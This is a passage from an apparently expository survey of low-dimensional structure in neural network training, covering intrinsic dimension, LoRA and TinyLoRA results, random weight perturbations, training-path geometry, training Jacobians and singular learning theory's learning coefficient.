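A pretrained model is a very good starting point, so by this argument it should need few dimensions to learn a related task. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) had already reported this. RoBERTa-Large, the 335-million-parameter model that Urdshals and colleagues cite, reached the 90% threshold with 207 trained numbers on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 on a similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples.

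Storing an ordinary random matrix P for a model of this size and 1,000 dimensions would take 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transform that doesn't require storing the full matrix. They also used some of the trained parameters to adjust how strongly each layer changes. Without that adjustment, the figure of 207 rises to 322.

The 90% threshold is lenient for tasks like these. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%, and a model that always gives the more common answer scores at least 50% on a task with two possible answers. The trends are more convincing than the individual figures. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured intrinsic dimension every 10,000 steps, it kept falling for all six tasks they tried. Across a wide range of public models, those with more parameters generally needed fewer dimensions.

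### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made small updates practical. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With rank r = 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so together they contain 8,192 parameters. B starts at zero, so the model starts as an exact copy of the original, and α sets the scale of the update. Even at rank 1, LoRA on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B trains about 3 million parameters. Because A and B both change, these updates don't lie in one fixed subspace.

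Researchers disagreed for some time about whether LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reported experiments that used ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately each time. High-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning in supervised training on small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. Lower-rank adapters matched it at first but then fell behind, sooner the lower their rank, as if they had run out of capacity. LoRA also did worse with large batches, whatever its rank, and when applied only to the attention layers. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at equal learning rates would be misleading.

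The limit on capacity matters most for training that resembles pretraining. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using both about 100,000 instruction examples and about 20 billion tokens of further pretraining text. Thinking Machines cite it to support the point that LoRA falls short on very large datasets. Even when the two methods score equally, they can reach different solutions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they leave weight matrices with very different singular value decompositions.

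Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of showing it worked solutions, needed the least capacity. On mathematics problems, Thinking Machines found that a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning. They had expected this because the training provides so little information. Each sampled answer is marked right or wrong, which provides about one bit, so 32 answers to each of 10,000 problems provide 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter has almost ten times that many parameters.

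Similarly, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rank-32 adapters trained on just 100 problems could match the mathematical accuracy of four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper calls the correction that reinforcement learning makes "low-dimensional", but its adapters contained 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the models, which would be 19 to 34 million for a model with 7 billion parameters.

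### TinyLoRA

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, even rank-1 LoRA may be far larger than necessary. To find out, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can shrink an update to a single number. It builds on an earlier method, LoRA-XS, which keeps the r strongest singular directions of each weight matrix, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, and trains only a small r × r matrix R between them:

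W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ.

TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices,

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u,

and trains only the weights v. Several layers can share the same v. Llama-3 70B has 560 matrices to adapt, so one number for each would already make 560. If they all share one number, changing it alters all 560 matrices at once. As in the method of Li and colleagues, training searches a small random subspace, but this one lies within the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. A rank of r = 2 worked best, and higher ranks made the results worse.

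Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. The model scored 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed at least a million to work well. They suggest this is because a supervised model must absorb every detail of the solutions it is shown, including wording that doesn't affect correctness, while the reward depends only on correctness.

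The size of the gain is much less certain than the final score, because the paper gives two different baselines. In the text, the untrained model scores 76%, so training 13 parameters adds 15 points. In the main results table, the untrained model scores 88.2% and training 13 parameters raises this to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. That table lists 76.0% as the score of the 3-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning improved the model by seven points relative to the lower baseline, but made it five points worse relative to the higher one.

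Even the higher baseline may be wrong for this model. The table labels the untrained and fully trained scores as the Instruct model's, but Morris and colleagues took them from SimpleRL-Zoo, a paper about reinforcement learning on base models, which have no instruction tuning. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) repeated such experiments in *How Low Can You Go* and found that the Instruct model had little left to gain. Even LoRA with far more parameters raised its score on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, by only 2.9 points.

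Comparisons among the TinyLoRA runs themselves don't depend on either baseline. The table below gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 parameters | 100,352 or 129,024 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.6 |

The 3B model scored 9.8 points lower with the smallest update than with the largest, while the 7B model scored only 4.5 points lower. This supports Morris and colleagues' claim that larger models need smaller updates, a trend Aghajanyan and colleagues also found. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

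### Why Qwen responds more than Llama

TinyLoRA works much better on Qwen models than on Llama models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same score, and that it barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 74% and that of Llama scored 60%.

Kulkarni and colleagues extended the comparison to ten models from four families. With at most four trained parameters, reinforcement learning with GRPO improved Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by no more than 1.9 points. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on MATH-500 with four parameters, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with LoRA, which trained 81 million. They also tried Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of settings already tried and uses it to choose the next ones. For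 the Qwen model, this found a 10.3-point gain with four parameters, so GRPO had missed some of the improvement possible within the subspace. For the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, it found hardly more than GRPO, which suggests that little improvement was possible within their subspaces.

One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that it did, and Thinking Machines chose a Llama model for their main experiments because Qwen's developers had described pretraining it on data that improves its mathematics. Training on similar problems is different from training on the test questions themselves, but either would leave less for fine-tuning to add. Differences in architecture could also contribute. Nobody has yet compared the effect of TinyLoRA on two models that differ only in whether their pretraining included the mathematical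 data.

Exposure to the training problems during pretraining also affects whether a generalisation bound for a tiny update is valid. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because a short description of the update gives a tight bound. For example, an update of thirteen 16-bit numbers has at most 2²⁰⁸ possible settings. Under the simplest bound of this kind, with 7,500 training problems, there is a 95% probability that every setting's true accuracy is at most about 10 percentage points below its training accuracy. This assumes that the starting model and the random matrices were fixed without reference to the training problems, so the guarantee no longer holds if those problems were in the pretraining data.

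Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a 7-billion-parameter robot controller, training between a handful and a few hundred numbers to change how high the robot holds an object it is carrying. This too changes how the model does something it can already do.

### Random search near pretrained weights

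RandOpt, the random search method from *Neural Thickets*, uses no training steps. It typically tries 5,000 random changes to a model, keeps the 50 versions that do best on a few hundred examples, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning, although the vote means each answer takes 50 times as much computation. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved performance on a task grew with model size. The improved versions tended to be better at one task and worse at others.

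The paper concludes that large pretrained models are surrounded by "thickets" of task experts. This is compatible with flat minima, since the pretraining loss averages over many tasks and can stay level where the losses on single tasks rise and fall. But it differs from finding a low intrinsic dimension. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on each of 7 billion weights moves the model a distance of about 84, but only about 0.001 along any one direction chosen in advance. If a task depended on a large move along a few particular directions, random noise would almost never produce that move. Random search can therefore succeed only if very many directions help or a tiny step along the right ones is enough.

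Some of the improvement was superficial. *Neural Thickets* attributed 19.0 points of one model's gain on GSM8K to fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 points to correcting wrong answers.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then showed that the method doesn't need to change the weights. They kept the model frozen and gave each copy its own fixed set of random numbers, which they added to the scores used to pick the next token, so that each copy favored some tokens over others. Selection and voting stayed the same. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of random changes to the weights and 77.7% for a majority vote over answers sampled from the original model.

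This seems to be because small random changes to the weights act mostly by shifting those same token scores. A linear approximation of the shift reproduced about 90% of the cases in which noise in the weights changed the model's preferred token. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that experts exist near pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. But RandOpt's accuracy is no longer good evidence for such experts, because variety, selection and voting can produce most of the same gains without changing the weights.

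### Adapting a model and describing it

These results support the claim that adapting a pretrained model can require only a few directions, but they don't show that the model itself uses only a few.

The toy case shows why. Suppose pretraining has produced 1,000 parameters that satisfy all ten constraints, and a new task requires only that the first group sum to 2 instead of 1. There is one equation to solve, so one random direction is enough and the new task has intrinsic dimension 1, while the original loss still has ten steep directions. Moving along that random direction also changes the other nine sums, but these don't affect the new task's loss. Changing the first sum while keeping the other nine correct would again take ten random directions.

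The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained are useless without the 7.6 billion pretrained weights they adjust, because they specify only the difference between the original model and the adjusted one. When training starts from random weights, the dimension can be large even for a modest network, and it was over 500,000 for ImageNet.

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of their tasks fell as pretraining went on, which is another reason to keep the two claims separate. If intrinsic dimension measured how many directions the model itself depends on, this would mean that RoBERTa became simpler as it learned more about language. A more natural reading is that a model that has already learned more needs less adjustment to perform each task.

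## Training paths compared across runs and architectures

Training a network in a random subspace shows how few directions it needs. Other researchers have recorded many complete runs of unrestricted training and counted the dimensions that the paths occupy.

### Predictions as points

Mao and colleagues compared networks by their predictions, because the weights of two different architectures are lists of different lengths and can't be compared directly. For each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a network gives ten probabilities. They sum to 1, so nine of them determine the tenth, and the full set of predictions is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, whatever the network's design. At one point in this space, called "ignorance", every class has a probability of 0.1 for every image, and most networks start there. At another, called "truth", the right class has a probability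 of 1 for every image.

If two networks give an image the class probabilities p and q, their distance on that image is

−log Σ_c √(p_c q_c),

and the distance between the networks is the average over all images. This is the Bhattacharyya distance. It is 0 for identical predictions, and with two classes the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.11 apart. A network's distance from truth is half its cross-entropy loss. Some other distances multiply the overlaps for the separate images instead of averaging their logarithms. With 50,000 images the product is practically zero for almost any two networks, so they would all look equally far apart.

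Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes along which a cloud of points varies most. Mao and colleagues used a variant that starts from the distances between all pairs of points. Some of its axes subtract from the squared distance between two points instead of adding to it, so the full set of axes reproduces every distance exactly.

The 151,407 snapshots came from 2,296 training runs, which covered six architectures, three optimisers, several batch sizes, and training with and without weight decay and data augmentation. The first three axes captured 76% of the differences between snapshots, and the first 50 captured 98%. For predictions on test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 snapshots, three axes captured 84%. Each percentage is 1 minus the square root of the share of the squared eigenvalues left out, not a share of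 variance, so 76% means that the remaining axes account for about 6% of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

### What the paths have in common

Networks learn at different speeds, so Mao and colleagues compared them at equal progress along the shortest route from assigning every class equal probability to predicting the correct labels with certainty. Architecture explained most of the remaining differences between training paths, followed by the optimiser and batch size. A large ResNet followed nearly the same path as a small one but got further along it in the same number of updates.

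None of the networks took the shortest route, along which predictions for all the images would improve at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. They also built a map from only four points: ignorance, truth, and two averages of the networks' predictions, one early in training and one late. For the runs they tested, this map preserved the distances about as well as the original one. The three main dimensions may therefore reflect little more than the networks' shared start, goal and order of learning.

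When Mao and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, the paths in prediction space again lay close to a low-dimensional surface. A low dimension in prediction space is therefore no sign that a network will generalise. Intrinsic dimension separates learning from memorising much better, because it is far higher for random labels than for true ones.

### Random walks that look low-dimensional

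Earlier studies had applied PCA to the weights recorded during a single run and found most of the variance in two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that this result says very little. They considered a random walk in which every step is independent of the others. Such a walk can use all directions equally, yet when there are many more dimensions than steps, the share of the variance along the k-th principal component is

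6/(π²k²).

The first principal component of the walk accounts for 61% of the variance, the first two for 76%, and the first 12 for 95%. Each position is the sum of all the steps before it, so positions close in time are close in space, and the largest differences are between the early and late parts of the walk. The first component mostly captures this slow change, and later components capture faster and smaller swings.

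Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. The variances of the training path's principal components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. They also argued that when a bowl-shaped loss curves more in some directions than others, the flattest directions dominate the components, because the walk travels furthest where the slope restrains it least. The main components of a single run therefore need not be the directions that affect the loss most.

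The random-walk artefact can't explain the agreement between runs that Mao and colleagues found. Their 76% would be unremarkable for a single path, since by the same formula three axes would capture about 92% of the variation in one random walk. But 2,296 independent random walks from the same point, in a space with enough dimensions, would travel in nearly perpendicular directions, and three axes would capture only about 0.1% of the variation among them.

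Mao and colleagues did a similar analysis of the weights of networks with the same design but different starting weights. The share of variance in the top few components fell in proportion to the number of starting points, as it would for independent walks. So the runs' predictions lie on a shared low-dimensional surface, but their weights do not.

### Hyper-ribbons

The predictions lie on a surface that is long in one dimension and narrower by a roughly constant factor in each successive one. Physicists call this shape a hyper-ribbon. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) worked out when it appears in linear regression.

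A linear model's errors on the training examples form a vector, which can be split into parts along the eigenvectors of the input correlation matrix. This matrix records how similar each pair of training inputs is. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the i-th part of the error by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue. The theory assumes that the eigenvalues shrink by a constant factor, λᵢ = e^(−c(i−1)). With c = 1 and η = 0.5, 100 steps remove 92% of the fourth part, 60% of the fifth and only 0.6% of the tenth. The later parts of the target are also smaller, so fitting them requires only small changes to the predictions.

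Three quantities control how thin the ribbon is:

- The decay rate c. In typical images, text and sound recordings, the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude.
- The size of the true weights relative to the random starting weights. Small starting weights make all the runs begin in nearly the same place, so the pull of the shared target dominates their paths. When the true weights are at least about nine times as large, there is a broad range of settings in which fewer than three dimensions hold 95% of the variance.
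- The number of steps. Longer training usually thickens the ribbon, because differences in starting weights then have time to affect the slowly learned parts.

Fast decay reduces the spread due to different starting weights but can increase the number of dimensions needed for the movement towards the target, so it doesn't always make the ribbon of training paths thinner. Batch noise also thickens the ribbon, more so when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is higher.

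The calculation averages over infinitely many starting points, so it describes the overlap between runs and avoids the random-walk artefact. Its relevance to deep networks depends on their resemblance to linear models. When Mao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, the classifiers' predictions traced a surface much like that of the deep networks, although they fitted the data less well. A map built only from the linear models captured much of the variation among the deep networks, but less than a map built from the deep networks themselves. The theory suggests, but does not prove, that the data and the common starting point cause the low dimension in deep networks.

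### The training Jacobian

A more direct way to find which directions training uses is to change the starting weights slightly and see how the final weights change. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis did this for every direction at once by differentiating through the whole of training. This gave them a matrix of the derivatives of each final weight with respect to each starting weight. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small changes along a set of perpendicular directions.

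On a quadratic loss, training preserves a change to the initial parameters along a direction of zero curvature, so the singular value is 1. Positive curvature shrinks the change, provided the learning rate is small enough for stable training, and negative curvature makes it grow.

Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and 4,810 parameters on small images of handwritten digits. Its singular values formed three groups, without sharp boundaries:

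| Group | Approximate number | Effect of training on a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 500 | Enlarges it, in some directions by orders of magnitude |
| Bulk | 3,000 | Leaves it almost exactly as it was |
| Stable | 750 | Shrinks it |

Along one typical bulk direction, changes of length 0.001 to 1,000 all kept nearly their full size through training. Along the most strongly stretched direction, the effect of a change stopped being proportional to its length before that length reached 1.

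Moving the weights along bulk directions had almost no effect on predictions for new digits. But when the inputs were images of random noise, the same movements changed predictions about as much as movements in other directions did. They also changed predictions for digits with inverted colours. A direction can therefore look irrelevant just because the test data don't reveal its effect. For example, if a pixel in the corner of the image is zero in every training image, the weights attached to it receive no gradient and keep their starting values, apart from any weight decay. These weights don't affect predictions for ordinary digits, but they do affect predictions for images in which that pixel isn't zero.

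The bulk subspaces of networks with different starting weights overlapped much more than chance would predict, and they also overlapped when one network trained on shuffled labels. When a network trained on random noise images, very few singular values were close to 1. The inputs therefore seem to matter much more than the labels, as in the hyper-ribbon theory. This comparison doesn't use PCA on a path, so the random-walk artefact doesn't affect it either.

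Even so, the network is low-dimensional only in a loose sense, because about 1,800 directions, more than a third of the total, lie outside the bulk. Training still worked when Belrose and Scherlis confined it to about 300 of the stable directions, so not all of the 1,800 are necessary.

They also computed the singular values for LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 61,706 parameters, trained on MNIST. Most were again very close to 1. The calculation took hundreds of processor-days. It didn't include the corresponding directions, so the evidence about predictions comes only from the smaller network.

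### Do separately trained networks share a weight subspace?

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue that when networks share an architecture, each layer's weights tend to converge on a common low-dimensional subspace, largely regardless of the starting weights and training data. Their evidence comes from more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of Llama-3 8B.

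The method stacks the corresponding weight matrices of all the models, subtracts an average, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions with the most variance. It then projects a model onto the leading directions and tests it. Five vision transformers not used to find the directions scored 87.8% after projection onto 16 of them, compared with 91.3% before. For the Mistral adapters, the leading directions preserved performance far better than the remaining ones.

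Describing a model with 16 directions still takes more than 16 numbers. For a layer with a 768 × 768 matrix, keeping 16 directions for the columns leaves 16 × 768 = 12,288 coefficients. Keeping 16 directions for both the rows and the columns leaves 16 × 16 = 256.

Critics have objected that most of these models were not trained independently. The 500 adapters all modify the same Mistral model, and the Llama models are fine-tuned versions of a single Llama model. Critics suspect that most of the vision transformers, which Kaushik and colleagues downloaded from a public repository without filtering, also have a common ancestor. Models with a common ancestor share most of their weights from the start. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) had already described a subspace for more than 60,000 fine-tuned copies of one image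 generator, each adapted to depict a different person, without claiming that the subspace was universal.

Even training runs that start from the same model can produce very different updates. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six different losses. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants that filter or reweight the answers produced almost the same update, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, moved the weights in a perpendicular subspace. It also scored highest on GSM8K, at 93.5% compared with 87–88%.

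Networks trained from scratch are also hard to compare because reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, moves the weights to a different point in weight space without changing the function. *Model Merging* (2026) gives this as a major reason why independently trained networks lie far apart even when they compute nearly the same function. The 64 hidden units of the digit network above can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. The method of Kaushik and colleagues requires weights that are already aligned, which is normally true of fine-tuned copies of one model but generally not of independently trained networks.

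The paper's most relevant test uses nine ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on different datasets. After the networks were projected onto a shared subspace, their average accuracy on tasks not used to find the subspace was 77.91%, compared with 81.00% for the original networks. Twenty image generators trained on different data also kept comparable image quality. These results are harder to dismiss, but the networks are few and convolutional. A 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights per input channel, and convolutional networks often learn similar edge detectors, so the architecture could produce much of the overlap. The paper's mathematical analysis addresses how accurately a shared subspace can be estimated, not whether a small one exists.

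The claim appears to contradict Mao and colleagues' finding that weights from different starting points share no small subspace, but the two studies measured different things. Mao and colleagues treated all of a network's weights as one long vector, while Kaushik and colleagues looked for common directions within each layer's matrices. Two matrices can have columns in the same 16-dimensional space and still be almost perpendicular when flattened into vectors, if they combine those 16 directions in unrelated ways. Transformers trained from scratch, with their hidden units matched before the comparison, would test the claim much better than fine-tuned copies.

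## Volume of low-loss regions and the learning coefficient

One can also measure the volume of parameter settings near a single trained network that have almost the same loss, instead of counting the directions that training uses or that several networks share. This volume can differ even when the Hessian is the same. For example, the losses w₁² and w₁² + w₂⁴ both have Hessian eigenvalues of 2 and 0 at the origin. Moving w₂ away from zero leaves the first loss unchanged but raises the second by w₂⁴, which is tiny for small changes and large for big ones.

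### The volume law

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers statistical models in which different parameters can give the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. Its central result describes how the volume V(ε) of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε approaches zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. Curvature is written h below to distinguish it from λ. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted the law to a small ball around one minimum, so different minima of the same network can have different coefficients.

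The loss of a regular model curves upwards in all d directions. The region with loss below ε is an ellipsoid with a half-width of √(2ε/h) along a direction of curvature h. Multiplying the d widths gives a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2, half the number of parameters. The curvatures affect only the constant factor c. A direction along which the loss doesn't change lowers λ by ½, and one along which the loss rises as a fourth power lowers it by ¼.

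| Loss near the minimum | Hessian eigenvalues | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2, 2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2, 0 | ¾ |
| w₁² | 2, 0 | ½ |
| ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² at (1, 1) | 2, 0 | ½ |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0, 0 | ½ |
| w₁²w₂² | 0, 0 | ½ |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0, 0 | ¼ |

With a single weight and the loss w⁴, the low-loss region runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼. For w₁²w₂², the region is a cross along the two axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is

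4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

Here λ is ½ and m is 2. When ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the area falls from 0.224 to 0.032, which is a factor of 7 instead of the factor of 10 that √ε alone would give.

For small enough tolerances, the exponent matters more than the curvature. The losses 0.01w² and w⁴ have equally wide low-loss regions at ε = 0.0001, but at ε = 0.00000001 the region for w⁴ is ten times as wide. Lau and colleagues also describe this in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to specify the weights, which grows by about λ when an already small tolerance is halved.

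The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to the exponent λ. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates stretches small volumes by a factor between two positive limits, which can change c but not λ. In the two-weight network, λ is therefore ½ at both the sharp minimum (10, 0.1) and the minimum (1, 1).

### Fit against degeneracy

In Bayesian statistics, the data turn a prior distribution over the weights into a posterior distribution. The posterior probability of the region around a minimum is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy. With n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

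F ≈ n × training loss + λ log n.

The first term favours a good fit, and the second favours degeneracy. Suppose minimum A's loss is 0.001 higher than minimum B's, but its learning coefficient is lower by 10. The posterior favours A up to about 117,000 examples and B beyond that. The posterior can therefore jump from a simpler solution to a more complex and more accurate one as data accumulate.

This formula replaces the ratio of Hessian determinants used in the temperature account of SGD. That ratio does not work when the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. Lau and colleagues point out that Smith and Le used the determinant version, which handles only the mildest kind of degeneracy.

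### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values of λ are hard to derive. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for every polynomial in two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only bounds for one family of small networks. For larger models, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling:

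1. Start at the trained weights w*, and choose the strength γ of a tether that pulls the weights back towards w*.
2. Take many small random steps. Each step moves the weights downhill on the loss of one batch, pulls them towards w* and adds random noise. The aim is to visit weights w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), where L is the training loss and β is normally 1/log n.
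3. Discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w*, and multiply the difference by nβ.

The result of the last step does not depend on how large a nonzero curvature is. Without the tether, the sampler's average squared displacement along a direction with curvature h is 1/(nβh), which raises the loss by an average of 1/(2nβ) for any h. Multiplying by nβ gives ½. The same calculation gives ¼ for a fourth-power direction and 0 for a free direction. In the two-weight network with n = 1,000, the sampler typically moves about 0.059 along the steep direction at (1, 1) and 0.008 at (10, 0.1), but the average rise in loss is 0.0035 at both points.

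The tether makes the estimate depend on a cutoff. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ × h/(h + γ/(nβ)),

so the estimate is half of MacKay's count of steep directions with a cutoff of γ/(nβ). The true λ has no cutoff. In practice, an estimate can leave out directions that are merely shallow as well as those that are free.

### Checks on networks with known coefficients

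Deep linear networks are useful for testing the estimator because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficients. A network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs has 2,000 weights. If it is trained to reproduce a 10 × 10 matrix of full rank, λ is 50, not 1,000, because the loss depends only on the 100 entries of the product of the two weight matrices. With ten hidden units λ is still 50, but it falls to 47 if the target matrix has rank 5, so the coefficient depends on the task as well as the architecture.

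Lau and colleagues built random deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, testing 54 to 100 networks of each size. Their estimates of the learning coefficient closely followed the known values, both at exact solutions and at solutions found by SGD. In a small ReLU network, the estimate stayed the same when they rescaled the layers across eight orders of magnitude, though they had to adjust the sampler's steps by hand to match the rescaling.

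Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, turned the linear networks into a benchmark and tested five samplers on it. They note that existing convergence proofs for such samplers generally don't apply to degenerate loss landscapes. The samplers still recovered useful information about the area around a minimum, and theory does not yet explain why.

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of nonlinear networks trained on real data. For a fully connected network with 1.86 million parameters, trained on MNIST, the estimated coefficient was about 1,000, far below half the parameter count. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. These settings also affect sharpness, so the result doesn't show that degeneracy caused the higher accuracy.

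The sampler's settings also affect the estimates. In the ResNet-18 experiments on learning rate, each sampling run lasted 3,000 steps. At the step size used, a direction with a curvature of 0.1 would need more than 10,000 steps to settle if the loss were quadratic, so it would contribute less than its full ½. Steps that are too large can make the estimate explode. If the tether is too weak, the sampler may move to a region of lower loss and return a negative estimate, and if it is too strong, it hides the shape of the landscape. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that the sampler needed tuning to stay numerically stable. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar models measured with the same settings. Urdshals and colleagues found that the estimates correlate with how much quantisation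 language models tolerate, which is an independent check at sizes where the true coefficient is unknown.

### Stages in transformer training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve of estimates, divided training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

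| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | To use a token's position, and to complete common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | To attend to the previous token, in two first-layer attention heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | To find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
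| After 17,000 | Nothing they could identify |

The first four stages also appeared in the other training runs, which used different random seeds. In a second experiment, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The estimate fell late in training, while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the Hessian trace showed only one of the four stage boundaries, although two of the boundaries were also clear from the loss.

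These results show that researchers can use the estimate to detect changes in a model without knowing beforehand what to look for. They are weaker evidence about degeneracy as the theory defines it, because the learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. A strong tether kept the sampler from moving steadily to lower loss. For the language model, γ was 100 and nβ was about 22, so for a quadratic loss the cutoff would be a curvature of about 4.6. That makes the estimate closer to a count of fairly steep directions than to the exponent in the volume law.

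The number of stages also depends on how much one smooths the curve and how level it must be to mark a boundary. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say a causal link remains to be shown.

### Direct measurements of basin volume

Another method is to fix a tolerance and estimate the volume itself. Huang and colleagues did this for the networks they had trained to give wrong answers on extra images. From each minimum they moved in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss reached 0.1. In n dimensions, the volume of the basin is the average of rⁿ multiplied by the volume of a ball of radius 1.

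On photographs of house numbers, the basins of networks that generalised well were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than the basins of those that generalised poorly. In a network with 270,000 parameters, the size of the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a basin only 9% wider in every direction has a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. They argue that this difference in volume is why training almost never ends in a bad minimum, even though such minima lie close to the training path.

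Because the method raises r to such a high power, the longest distance determines almost the whole average, so a rare flat direction can make a small basin look large. The method also counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the basin. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* uses better sampling and weights the volume by the distribution of starting weights, which keeps the volume finite. A volume at one tolerance is different from λ, which describes how the volume changes as the tolerance shrinks, so the basin with the larger volume at a loss of 0.1 may have the higher λ.

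### Basin volume and dataset size

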